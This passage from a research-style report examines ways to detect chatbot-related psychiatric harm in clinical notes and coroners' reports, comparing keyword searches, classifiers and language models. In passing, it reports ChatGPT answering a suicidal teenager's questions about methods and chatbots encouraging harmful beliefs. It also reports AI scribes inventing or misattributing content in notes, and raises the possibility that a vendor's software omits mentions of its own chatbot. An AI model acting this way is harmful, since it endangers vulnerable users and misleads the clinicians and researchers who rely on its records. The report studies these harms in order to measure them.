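2. It splits the text into sentences and words, reduces each word to its dictionary form (so that "playing" becomes "play") and labels it as a noun, verb and so on.
3. It tags every word on the list as internet, social media or online gaming.
4. It checks sequences of words. "Talk online" becomes social media and "playing Fortnite" becomes online gaming. This stage also removes tags that the third stage added by mistake.

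A version that finds mentions of chatbots could use the first stage to delete statements about AI scribes and the fourth stage to remove the tag from "AI" when it stands for a drug.

Sedgwick's team developed the rules using 200 notes that contained 243 mentions. They removed 115 of these (47%) because they were clearly irrelevant or repeated information filed elsewhere in the same patient's record. Counting every match would have given nearly twice the true number.

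To test the software, two researchers then divided 5,972 other notes between them and marked every relevant mention by hand, 535 in all. The software found roughly 500 of these (a recall of 0.94) and raised about 16 false alarms (a precision of 0.97). The researchers read every note, including those without any word on the list, so the recall figure also accounts for mentions that a keyword search would have missed.

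The test was easier than a search for chatbot harm would be. The notes came from the same 200 patients whose records were used to develop the rules, and the team left out notes of fewer than 50 words. The software could not recognise negation or tell a patient's use from a relative's, so its precision of 0.97 is for mentions of online activity, whether or not the patient had been online. It handled general words like "computer" poorly and sometimes classified "playing games on the computer" as internet use instead of gaming.

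#### Agreement on harm

Sedgwick's team also wanted to know whether each mention was detrimental, supportive or neutral for the young person. Two researchers independently labelled 30 of the notes. They agreed almost perfectly on what the note mentioned (kappa 0.91), but less well on which of these three labels applied (kappa 0.68). The team therefore automated the search for mentions and left the judgement of harm to people.

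Both kappas are imprecise because the sample was only thirty notes, but the gap between them is easy to understand. A reader can see whether a note mentions Instagram, but the note may contain only half a sentence about whether Instagram harmed the patient. The researchers found that such passages often lacked detail. They also had to adopt conventions that others might dispute, such as counting any mention of enjoyment as supportive unless something in the note contradicted it. Under that convention, a note about a boy who happily played games until four in the morning could have been counted as supportive.

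By these conventions, 38% of the 128 remaining mentions were detrimental, 34% supportive and 28% neutral. In 17 of the 44 supportive mentions, the clinician had recommended something online. Notes about chatbots will also contain clinicians' recommendations, so a search for patients' own use has to separate the two.

Software can't settle this kind of disagreement, because developers train and score it against human labels. If two careful readers would label the same note differently, the software's score depends partly on whose labels were used. In Denmark and at Vanderbilt, people made the final judgement about harm.

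### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from notes that people have labeled, instead of following rules that people wrote. It finds the words and phrases that distinguish one label from another. The best classifier in the comparison by Hua and colleagues gave each word or short phrase a weight that rose with its frequency in a note and fell with the number of notes it appeared in, so common words counted for little. It then combined many small decision trees to predict whether the patient had psychosis.

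Researchers usually report such results as an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The score is 1 for a perfect search and is low if either part is low. Hua's keyword list scored 0.41 despite perfect recall. The hospital's diagnosis codes scored 0.76 and the trained classifier scored 0.89. BlueBERT, a small language model already trained on medical text, scored 0.88 after further training on the McLean notes.

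The keywords were still useful as a filter. When Hua's team gave the classifier only the sentences that contained a psychosis word, its F1 score rose from 0.86 to 0.89. The team had first deleted template text, which a classifier might learn to recognise instead of the illness, and duplicated passages, which might appear in both the training and test data and make the classifier seem more accurate than it is.

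A classifier can learn that "denies" matters, or that "mother asked" usually refers to someone other than the patient, but only if the training notes contain enough examples. The shortage of examples is the main obstacle to training one for chatbot harm. Hua's team had 1,196 cases of psychosis, while the Danish and Vanderbilt searches found 66 patients in total, in two languages and under two definitions.

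Some concepts are hard for software to detect even after training. NIHR Maudsley BRC reports that its classifier for "concrete thinking", an inability to think in abstractions, has a precision of 84% but a recall of 41%. The classifier has to exclude phrases such as "concrete floor" and "concrete plan", and in doing so it misses more than half of the real cases.

### Large language models

A large language model doesn't need a word list or labelled notes. A researcher can give it a whole note and ask in plain words whether the note describes a chatbot making the patient worse. The model could in principle recognise "an app on his phone kept agreeing with him" as a reference to a chatbot, which a keyword list would miss, and identify when the mother, rather than the patient, asked ChatGPT about the tablets.

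Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, tested how well this works on Spanish-language notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. They gave 11 openly available models 358 notes and asked about 109 concepts, such as guilt, delusions and cocaine, one concept and one note at a time. Two clinicians had already labelled the notes. The table shows results, averaged over the concepts, for the model that did best without extra training and for one of the worst.

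| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8B, question only | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-small, question only | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-small, with up to five examples | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-small, after training on the hospital's notes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Without extra training, most of the models produced too many false positives. An older pattern-matching tool, which researchers had built from the same hospital's notes, scored 0.85, higher than all of the models. After training on 1,477 labelled notes, the 11 models scored between 0.75 and 0.86, and several scored higher than the tool.

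The pattern-matching tool still beat every trained model at finding mentions of cocaine and electroconvulsive therapy, which clinicians write in only two or three ways. "ChatGPT" is also written in only a few ways. All the models did relatively poorly on "adverse effects" and "poor response to psychotropic medications". To recognise these, a model must infer what a drug did to the patient, much as it would have to infer what a chatbot did.

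Scores also varied more for rare concepts, and the averages exclude the rarest. The researchers labelled 136 concepts but left out 27 that appeared fewer than three times in either the training or the test notes. Harm from a chatbot would almost certainly have been left out for the same reason.

Results on subtle symptoms in other notes are also uneven. *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors* (2026) tested models on 85 notes from 22 patients. Their average F1 score was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for simple word matching. The best model, FLAN-T5, scored 0.92 on sleep problems but only 0.47 on weight change. The models did better than the simpler method here but worse at first in Colombia, largely because the comparison there was with a set of patterns fitted to one hospital's notes, a much stronger baseline than simple word matching.

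*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, which tested 46 models on 380 general hospital notes and 29 conditions. The best F1 score was 72.5%. GPT-4 had a precision of 83% but a recall of 61%, so it missed about two in five of the conditions the human readers found. One very small model answered yes almost every time, which gave it a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%.

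The models in the Colombian and general hospital studies all date from early 2025 or before, and those on sale in late 2026 are far more capable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger and more recent models improved particularly in precision, which is encouraging for searches for something rare. GPT-4o, an older model, already did very well on one well-defined task. In a study described in the 2026 review, it staged patients' cognitive impairment from their notes with a kappa of 0.95 against experts.

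Artificial notes might make up for the shortage of real examples. Frydman-Gani and colleagues used a language model to write 1,223 artificial documents around short phrases from real notes, then trained Mistral-small on them. The first attempt scored only 0.49 because the documents mentioned many symptoms that nobody had labelled. After the team labelled these with the pattern-matching tool, Mistral-small scored 0.79, not far below the 0.86 it reached with real notes. No such tool exists yet for harm from chatbots.

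Language models have problems that word lists don't. In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) warn that a model may give too much weight to an explicit denial or misread the social context, and can give different answers when run again on the same note. They recommend turning off randomness in the model's output and recording the exact version and settings. They also suggest asking for a score from −3 to 3 instead of a yes or no, so that a team could read every note scoring above −1 if it feared missing cases, or only those scoring 3 if it had little time.

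Making the model quote the words it relied on also helps. Mukherjee's team used software to check whether such quotations appeared in the note. A person can then judge one sentence instead of rereading the whole note, and quickly see if "AI" refers to a scribe.

Speed is another reason to begin with keywords. Saha and Edgcomb's larger model took about 25 minutes to score 200 invented notes. At that rate, scoring the 10.7 million Danish notes would take two and a half years. A hospital could shorten this by dividing the work among many computers, but a keyword search would take minutes.

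### False alarms when harm is rare

A classifier that looks accurate in testing can be almost useless on ordinary records. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues that used a language model to look for mental health content in 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. On the 370 conversations that people also coded, the model had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%.

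These three figures reveal how common mental health content was among the 370. If p is the share of relevant conversations, then

precision = 0.87p ÷ (0.87p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of all conversations that the classifier correctly flags. The denominator adds the false alarms, which are 5% of irrelevant conversations. Setting the precision to 0.67 gives p ≈ 0.10, so about one conversation in ten was relevant. The table shows how the same classifier would perform if relevant conversations were rarer.

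| Share that is relevant | Correct flags per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 9,048 | 4,480 | 67% |
| 1% | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 4,995 | 2% |

One in 59,000 of the Danish notes matched the search terms, so a classifier this accurate would wrongly flag about 3,400 notes for every one it flagged correctly.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's headline figures. McBain's team counted 4.90% of the conversations as having any mental health content, and 0.21% as involving a real person seeking help for a psychological problem. But a classifier with a specificity of 95% would flag 5% of conversations even if none were relevant. Unless the classifier was more specific on the full collection than on the 370, a large part of the 4.90% could be false alarms.

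Searching for an exact product name largely avoids this problem, because people almost never type "ChatGPT" by accident, while many ordinary sentences somewhat resemble a description of harm. Even if all 181 notes that the Danish search returned had been false alarms, the search would still have excluded more than 99.998% of the irrelevant notes. A classifier with a specificity of 95% would have returned about 536,000 notes by mistake.

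Software has to infer from context whether a note describes harm, and it will sometimes be wrong. To limit these errors, it can search for the AI's name first and judge harm only in the notes that match. Among the 126 Danish patients with a matching note, a classifier as accurate as McBain's would flag about 33 of the 38 with apparent harm and 4 or 5 of the others, a precision of 88%. With so few notes, though, people could read them all instead.

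With this approach, a note that doesn't contain the name never reaches the second step, however good the classifier or the reader is.

### Checking what the search missed

A team can estimate recall by reading a random sample of the notes that the search did not return. If it reads one in 20 of them and finds 3 that the search should have returned, it can estimate that the search missed about 60 in all. The estimated recall is the number of true cases the search found divided by that number plus 60.

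The estimate is rough unless the sample contains a fair number of missed cases. In the earlier invented example, a search of 10,000 notes found 80 true cases. A team that read 500 of the notes the search didn't return would probably find about one more. It would then estimate that the search missed 20 cases and had a recall of 80%, which is correct in this example. But by chance alone, a sample could contain one case if the unreturned notes held anywhere from 1 to about 109, so the true recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%.

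Sedgwick and colleagues could measure recall by reading 5,972 notes because about nine in every hundred mentioned online activity. Real mentions of chatbots are far rarer. In the same number of random Danish notes, the chance of finding even one that matched the chatbot terms would be about one in ten.

Finding no missed mentions in such a sample would be only weak evidence that the search had found most of them. When a random sample of n notes contains no missed mentions, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 6,000 notes, that limit is 1 in 2,000, or up to 5,400 missed mentions across 10.7 million notes. Even if all 181 notes the Danish search returned were true mentions, its recall could still be as low as 3%.

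To show that the search found at least 80% of the mentions, the team would have to rule out that it missed more than 45 notes, or about 1 in 237,000. They would need to read about 710,000 notes without finding one that the search missed. At a minute per note, this would take one person about seven years. It would also probably fail, because even if the search had missed only 20 notes, a sample that large would probably contain at least one of them.

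A team can reduce the work by sampling where missed notes are most likely to be. Suppose a looser list with words like "app", "online" and "computer" returned another 20,000 Danish notes, and 40 of these were about chatbots. That is one in 500, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about six. The sample would not measure how many mentions the looser list also missed. The London catalogue's recall figures have a similar limit, since testers worked partly from notes that a keyword search had retrieved. If a clinician wrote that a patient's thinking was "very literal", a search for "concrete" would not bring that note into the test, so missing it would not lower the tool's recall figure.

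Another way to estimate recall is to compare the results of two different searches. If a keyword search finds 80 true cases and a language model finds 70, 60 of the cases might appear in both sets. The keyword search would then have found 60 of the model's 70 cases, which suggests a recall of about 86%. This works only if the two methods miss different notes. Both are likely to miss the vaguest ones, so the true recall would be lower.

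## Whether a search works in other hospitals, for other products and in later years

A search's precision and recall show how well it worked on one hospital's notes from one period. Neither the Danish team nor the Vanderbilt team tried its search at a second hospital. The best evidence so far on how well such searches work elsewhere comes from tools that detect other things, such as self-harm.

### Other hospitals

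In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that finds self-harm in triage notes, the few lines a nurse types when a patient arrives at an emergency department. They had trained it on the Royal Melbourne Hospital's notes from 2012 to 2017. They then ran it, unchanged, on that hospital's notes from the next four years and on ten years of notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km from Melbourne. Annotators had labelled both hospitals' notes using the same definitions.

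| Notes searched | Number of notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne, 2012–2017 (kept out of the training) | 79,823 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Royal Melbourne, 2018–2021 | 329,655 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Latrobe, 2012–2021 | 316,877 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The tool lost more accuracy by moving to Latrobe than by running for four more years in Melbourne. Its total was still almost right, though. The number of notes a search flags equals the number of true cases times recall divided by precision, and at Latrobe

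0.73 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.03.

The tool flagged only about 3% more notes than there were cases, because it missed nearly as many cases as it falsely flagged. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants a total rather than a list of patients. But these errors balanced only on average. Precision at Latrobe dropped between early 2017 and early 2019, and recall declined from the second half of 2020 onwards. When recall falls, the count falls too, even if just as many people harm themselves.

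Unfamiliar vocabulary explains little of the loss in performance. After spelling correction, about three quarters of the distinct words in Latrobe's notes also appeared in the training notes, much the same share as for the later Melbourne notes. Word frequencies differed more. Latrobe's patients had more often swallowed medication, whether or not they meant to harm themselves, so words like "taken" and "mg" did not indicate self-harm in the same way there. Latrobe's nurses also wrote notes about twice as long, which gave the tool more opportunities for error.

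Training a tool on a hospital's own notes can restore its performance, but this takes a lot of labelling and enough cases to learn from. On a measure that combines precision and recall over every possible cut-off, the tool scored 0.84 in Melbourne and 0.78 at Latrobe. A version trained only on Latrobe's notes reached 0.85, but it needed six years of them. Rozova's team estimated the labelling at 6,320 hours. Their rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes suggests that this covers all ten years of notes, and that six years would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. Those six years also contained some 3,200 cases of self-harm, far more than the 28 cases of AI psychosis found at Vanderbilt.

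*A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, from 2017, found no benefit from retraining when two US health systems, UPMC and Intermountain Healthcare, exchanged flu-detection tools. Each tool had a parser, which picks out findings such as fever from the notes, and a classifier, which turns the findings into a probability of flu. At UPMC, Intermountain's tool ranked a patient with flu above one without it 87% of the time. Retraining the classifier on UPMC's patients lowered this to 84%, while switching to UPMC's own parser raised it to 91%, so the problem there was in reading the local notes. At Intermountain, however, the local parser did worse than UPMC's.

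Large language models lose accuracy in a new hospital too. Frydman-Gani and colleagues also tested their 11 trained models on 309 notes from a second Colombian psychiatric hospital. F1 scores fell by 0.02 to 0.16, and larger models generally lost less. The largest fall was mainly due to lower recall, so that model would have undercounted. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* also reports a comparison of two tools for finding suicidality in patients with eating disorders, one from London and one from New York. Results were inconsistent despite the shared language, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.68 for the London tool and 0.87 and 0.72 for the New York tool.

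Some tools work well outside the hospital where they were built. *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms* found that a Mayo Clinic tool for extracting details from notes on hip replacements stayed accurate at Michigan Medicine and the University of Iowa, and became more accurate when researchers corrected its recurring errors. Surgeons probably describe a hip replacement in much the same terms everywhere, whereas psychiatric notes record what patients said, which varies far more.

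A search can also miss cases because the software never receives the relevant records. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* describes a site that kept many of its dermatology records on paper, so a search for eczema missed many patients. Other sites had no category matching the "radiology notes" an algorithm required, and staff had to work out which local documents corresponded to it. A search for mentions of chatbots would miss cases in the same way at a hospital that stores its psychologists' session notes outside the main record.

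A search may appear to work better at one hospital than another because each hospital checked the results differently. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* reports on a search for unstable housing in the records of three US health systems. The search did best at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.96. Staff there had added local terms, but they had also built a more accurate set of test cases. The other two systems checked the results against patient questionnaires, which often lacked a specific question about housing.

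A list of product names should work better in other hospitals than most of these tools, because "ChatGPT" is the same word in Aarhus and Nashville. General terms transfer less well. "AI" becomes "IA" in Spanish, and in English it also abbreviates a type of cancer drug that will appear more often in a general hospital's records than in a psychiatric hospital's. There is little evidence from other languages, since the review of psychiatric notes covered only notes in English. Of its 101 studies, 24 used records from the same London trust.

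### Other products

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT was the documented product for only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis. A search for that name alone could therefore have missed up to 13 of them (46%). With so few patients, the share that such a search would find could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. This recall is measured against Vanderbilt's longer list, which must also have missed some patients.

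The Danish list also covered "chatbot", but it left out "AI" and named no product other than ChatGPT. The team chose ChatGPT because it dominated the market and because Danes seemed to use the name for chatbots in general. If Danish clinicians worded their notes as Vanderbilt's did, and none of the notes about other or unnamed products said "chatbot", the 38 Danish patients would be 15 out of every 28, or 53.6%, of a true total of about 71. If all of those notes said "chatbot", the team would have found no more patients by adding Vanderbilt's terms. The real figure is probably in between.

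The list also missed some misspellings of ChatGPT. The chatbot had suggested "ChatGBT" twice and "Chat GTP" only with a space, so the search would have missed a note that said "ChatGTP". Rozova's tool had the same weakness, because it corrected only misspellings that had appeared in its training data. It gave a note about "polupharmacy" (polypharmacy, here an overdose of several drugs) a 0.1% chance of describing self-harm.

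Longer lists help only when the clinician wrote something that points to an AI. The notes in this table are invented.

| What the patient used | What the note says | Danish list | "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT told him he was right" | Finds it | Misses it |
| An unnamed chatbot | "An AI told him he was right" | Misses it | Finds it |
| A companion app | "Sarai told him he was right" | Misses it | Misses it |
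| An AI summary in a search engine | "Googled his tablets and stopped them" | Misses it | Misses it |
| Nothing, but software refused his benefits | "Low since his benefits stopped" | Misses it | Misses it |

According to McGill University, Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle, had created an AI girlfriend named Sarai on the companion app Replika. If a clinician had written down only her name, the note would have seemed to be about a person. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, presents the same difficulty. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* mentions a lawsuit against the company by the family of a teenager who reportedly died by suicide after using its chatbot, so a search should not miss these products.

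Adding "Replika", "Character.AI" and phrases such as "AI girlfriend" to the search terms would take little extra work. The Danish team had only 181 notes to read and could have used a much longer list. A longer list would still miss notes that gave only a companion's name, such as "Sarai", unless staff asked who Sarai was and recorded the answer.

AI inside search engines and phones is harder to find in records because the patient may not notice it. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reports that AI-generated search summaries, like chatbots, can give faulty health advice. Someone who stops a medicine after reading such a summary will probably tell the doctor that he looked it up online. The doctor cannot tell from this whether the patient read a hospital's website or an AI-generated summary. Searching the notes for "Google" or "online" would return both kinds of case, along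 with many unrelated notes.

In the last row of the table, the man never used an AI. An agency used software to refuse his claim, or an employer used it to reject his job application, and he knows only the result. His doctor can therefore record the depression that followed but not its connection to an AI. A researcher could instead start from the agency's list of automated decisions and check the later health records of the people affected. This would no longer be a search for mentions of AI, and the agency would have to hand over the list.

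### Later years

Rozova's tool lost only two or three points over four years in Melbourne, but the words for an overdose change much less than the names of AI products. Google renamed its chatbot Bard as Gemini in 2024, so a search using either name alone would cover only part of the period. A fixed list of names will find a shrinking share of cases as people move to products released after it was written. Searching the old notes again with each new list would at least keep the years comparable.

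Brand names can also become ordinary words. ConsultantLive's *Your Patient's New Therapist Is an AI. Now What?* tells clinicians to expect patients who say "Chat told me this". A search for "chat" would also return notes about ordinary conversations and, in French records, notes that mention cats. If people call every chatbot "ChatGPT", a search for that name will find more cases but will no longer show whose product was involved. Some of Vanderbilt's 15 patients may have been using a chatbot other than ChatGPT.

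AI use may also become too ordinary to write down. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Few clinicians would record that a patient had used a search engine, and they may come to treat chatbots the same way. They would probably stop recording harmless use before harmful use, which would make chatbots look more dangerous. In Denmark, 38 of the 126 patients with a matching note had apparent harm, or 30%. If clinicians had not recorded chatbot use for half of the other 88, the share would have been 38 of 82, or 46%, even though no more patients had been harmed.

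Advice to clinicians could instead increase the number of times records mention AI. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, from September 2026, sets out what to ask patients: what AI they use, why they use it, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their grip on reality, safety and daily functioning. A hospital that adopted it would record far more mentions within months. A new computer system can also change records suddenly. The wording of Latrobe's notes abruptly became more like Melbourne's around April 2019, when the hospital installed one.

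### Notes that AI tools write

AI scribes change what gets recorded in ways that are hard to predict. A tired doctor might leave out a passing remark about ChatGPT that the software would keep. But the software may also drop the remark, attribute it to the wrong person or invent one.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, found all of these kinds of error. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient listening AI tool for 7,545 notes and themselves checked 356 of the drafts.

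| Error in the draft | Share of drafts | Example | What the same error could do to a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | Left out the patient's use of supplements | Lose a remark about a chatbot |
| Invented content | 11.5% | Added advice on substance abuse that nobody gave | Create a false mention |
| Wrong inclusion | 9.3% | Attributed a clinician's comment to the patient | Turn a doctor's suggestion into the patient's own use |

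In one draft note, the tool recorded that the patient could use a computer. The doctor considered this irrelevant, but a researcher looking for harm from technology might find such details useful. In another draft, the tool listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. If it attributed a spouse's chatbot use to the patient in the same way, it would create a false case that no later reader could detect from the note.

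These percentages are for drafts that doctors had not yet corrected, but the doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which editing figures existed. The 31 doctors were volunteers judging notes on their own appointments, and none was a psychiatrist. Psychiatric summaries may be harder to write accurately. The 2026 review describes a study of 20 cases at Zurich's psychiatric university hospital in which 40% of the AI-written discharge summaries contained invented content. Newer models may well do better.

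Even an accurate note-writing tool would make counts from before and after its introduction hard to compare. If doctors write down half of patients' remarks about chatbots and the tool keeps 80% of them, recorded mentions rise by 60% when the hospital switches it on. Researchers could allow for this by comparing doctors who use the tool with those who don't in the same months, but only if the record shows whether the doctor or the tool drafted each note. *Investigating ambient voice technology as a tool to increase clinical contact time* reports that South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust is already trialling automatic notes and reports in its services for children and adolescents, the age group whose notes Sedgwick's team searched.

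#### Errors that pass into later notes

Hospitals also use AI to summarise existing records, so one tool may repeat what another got wrong. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (November 2026) tested this on the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database that predates AI-written notes. They had a language model add an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to a note and then asked other models to summarise the whole record.

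The main model tested included the false possible diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost never presented the possible diagnosis as confirmed. The usual automatic measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem. A doctor who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, and seven of those 14 still reached the summary.

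Liu's team also padded the records with accurate-looking AI summaries of earlier notes. When these made up half of the record, the final summary scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, than when copied or standard text made up half. Rewording the copied text with AI had no measurable effect, so the loss came from what the AI summaries contained. The loss was modest, about half the variation between runs of the model.

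The added text was artificial and the records were old, so the rates do not show how often this happens in hospitals today. The experiment also tested only one round of summarising and included no mentions of chatbots. But a phrase like "possible overuse of ChatGPT" could spread in the same way. A search would then return several notes that seem to confirm each other but all repeat one mistake. Counting patients instead of notes, as the Danish and Vanderbilt teams did, keeps the copies from inflating the total, but it does not remove the false case, and the repetition may make a reader more confident in it. Readers would need to trace each claim back to the earliest note that contains it.

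#### Independence from the tool's maker

Note-writing software decides which parts of a conversation to keep. Unlike a nurse, a company that sells both this software and chatbots has a stake in how safe a chatbot looks. A smaller firm whose product runs on a chatbot maker's model may have one too. Even if no company deliberately hides anything, a model trained to leave out small talk might drop "I asked ChatGPT about it."

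The clinician still approves the note and can restore what is missing, but may not notice an omission when reading a fluent draft at the end of a clinic. Outsiders may also need the vendor's help to learn how carefully clinicians check the drafts. Taylor and colleagues got their editing figures from the tool's supplier, which could provide them for individual notes in only 960 of the 7,545 cases.

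A hospital could test the software with acted appointments. In each one, the actor would mention that a chatbot had encouraged a harmful belief, naming the vendor's chatbot in some appointments and a competitor's in others. Staff would then compare the draft notes with the recordings. If the software left out the name of the vendor's chatbot more often than the competitor's, researchers could not use its notes to compare the two products.

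## Coroners' reports and court decisions

After someone dies, nobody can ask them about their chatbot use, but the police can examine their phone. Coroners and courts therefore sometimes see the conversations themselves. The researchers in the Danish and Vanderbilt studies read hospital notes, not conversations, and the patients could choose whether to mention their chatbot use.

### What an inquest records

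A coroner in England and Wales is a judge who investigates violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. The coroner establishes the facts at a hearing called an inquest. *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests* (Carter, 2026) explains that the coroner has to answer four questions: who the person was, and when, where and how they died. To record a suicide, the coroner must find it more likely than not that the person acted deliberately and intended to die. Other possible conclusions include accident and, where the evidence doesn't settle the matter, "open". None of the four questions is about technology, so a chatbot comes up only if a witness or investigator thinks it helps to explain how the person died.

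Coroners must also write a prevention of future deaths report if an investigation gives them reason to fear that other people will die in similar circumstances and they believe that someone should act. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026) set out the rules. The coroner can send the report to any person or organisation with the power to act, but cannot recommend a particular measure. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, but the coroner cannot punish a poor reply or a failure to reply. The danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation, so a report can name a chatbot that the coroner did not think had done harm. Only the text of the report can show what the coroner thought.

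The judiciary publishes these reports in a searchable database, which it does not do for ordinary inquests, so they are the obvious place to search. But coroners write very few of them. The first three figures below come from the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 1 May 2025* (2025) and the last from the law firm RWK Goodman (2026).

| England and Wales, 2023 | Number | Share of the row above |
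|---|---|---|
| Deaths registered | 581,367 | |
| Deaths referred to a coroner | About 198,000 | 34% |
| Inquests | 36,855 | 19% |
| Prevention reports | 569 | 1.5% |

The last percentage is approximate because a report written in 2023 may concern an earlier death. In 2024 coroners wrote 713 reports, a quarter more than in 2023. If the share of reports that mention chatbots had stayed the same, the number that mention them would also have grown by a quarter.

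Coroners write reports about a similar proportion of suicides. Anthony, Aronson and colleagues (2024), in *Preventable suicides involving medicines*, screened all 3,037 reports available at the end of 2019 and found 734 that involved a suicide, typically 118 a year. England and Wales had 5,691 suicides in 2019, so coroners wrote a report for about one in 50. If they treat chatbots like any other concern, 50 suicides in which a chatbot played a part would lead to about one report.

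Whether a death leads to such a report depends heavily on the coroner. Of the 100 reports that Anthony and colleagues studied in detail, coroners in the north-west of England wrote 22 and coroners in the north-east wrote 3. Anthony and colleagues also cite interviews from 2009 in which only half of 32 senior coroners regarded public health as a key part of the job. A cluster of reports about chatbots from one area might therefore mean only that its coroner writes a lot of reports.

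### The inquest of Luca Cella Walker

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died in May 2025. At his inquest in Winchester in March 2026, a detective testified that police had found ChatGPT conversations from the hours before his death in which he asked about methods of suicide. According to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026), the detective said that the chatbot was built to suggest sources of help, such as the charity Samaritans, but had gone on to answer his questions. The court also heard that a harsh culture at his former school had been a "formative" factor in his difficulties. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that the coroner recorded a suicide.

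The evidence came from his phone. His parents told the court that they had known nothing of his struggles, so they could not have mentioned ChatGPT to a doctor, a teacher or the police.

The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, told the inquest that he was concerned about the impact of AI software but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. Neither account of the inquest mentions a prevention report. The rules did not require him to have a solution, and he could have simply stated his concern to OpenAI. But the duty to report applies only if the coroner believes that someone should act, and a coroner who thinks a problem is too large for any one recipient may decide that a report would serve no purpose.

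If Wilkinson wrote no report, a search of the published reports for "ChatGPT" will not find this death, even though the police had established the chatbot use, a witness had described it in open court and the coroner had said that it worried him. Journalists in the courtroom recorded the information. Every step towards counting the death succeeded until the coroner chose which document to write.

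AI also comes up in inquests that don't establish that it caused any harm. In Bolton, a coroner recorded an open conclusion on a 23-year-old woman who had been dead for about a year before anyone found her. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports that the last recorded activity on her phone was messages to ChatGPT asking for help. The pathologist could not determine why she died. Someone searching news reports of inquests for "ChatGPT" would find her case alongside Walker's and would have to leave it out of a count of harms, or at least count it separately.

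### Searching the published reports

Until recently, the judiciary's website sorted prevention reports into broad categories such as "suicide" and "child death", which researchers used to find reports. The categories were unreliable. Carter quotes Georgia Richards, who runs a database of the reports, as writing that "only 1 in 5 suicides were correctly catalogued" under suicide.

That figure comes from the study by Anthony and colleagues, who included Richards, and it covers only reports involving medicines. The website had filed 19 of the 100 reports under suicide, and many of the others under hospitals or community healthcare. The suicide category began only in January 2015, so reports from the first year and a half of the study period could not have been in it.

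For suicides in general, the category was probably more complete. ONS, the national statistics office, found 164 reports in it from January 2021 to October 2022, or about 89 a year. If coroners were still writing about 118 such reports a year, as they were before 2020, the category held roughly three quarters of them. That comparison is rough too, because Anthony's team used a wider definition of suicide than ONS did. Either way, anyone who relied on the category would have missed many reports without knowing which ones.

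A language model can read every coroner's report. *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) repeated an Office for National Statistics (ONS) study that had found 37 reports on suicides of people aged 18 or under, published between January 2015 and November 2023. The software downloaded all 4,249 reports going back to 2013, turned scanned pages into text and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether each one concerned such a suicide. Coroners often leave out the person's age, so the model was allowed to infer it from clues such as a school year. It found 62 reports in the ONS period, and the whole analysis took just over eight minutes.

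Three clinicians then read 144 reports, half of which the model had flagged, without knowing its answers. Their consensus matched the model's classification for 91% of the reports (kappa 0.82). Even if all of the about 13 disagreements were false alarms from the period ONS had covered, 49 true cases would remain, well above 37. The test provides much weaker evidence about what the model missed, because the clinicians read only 72 of the roughly 4,200 reports it had not flagged.

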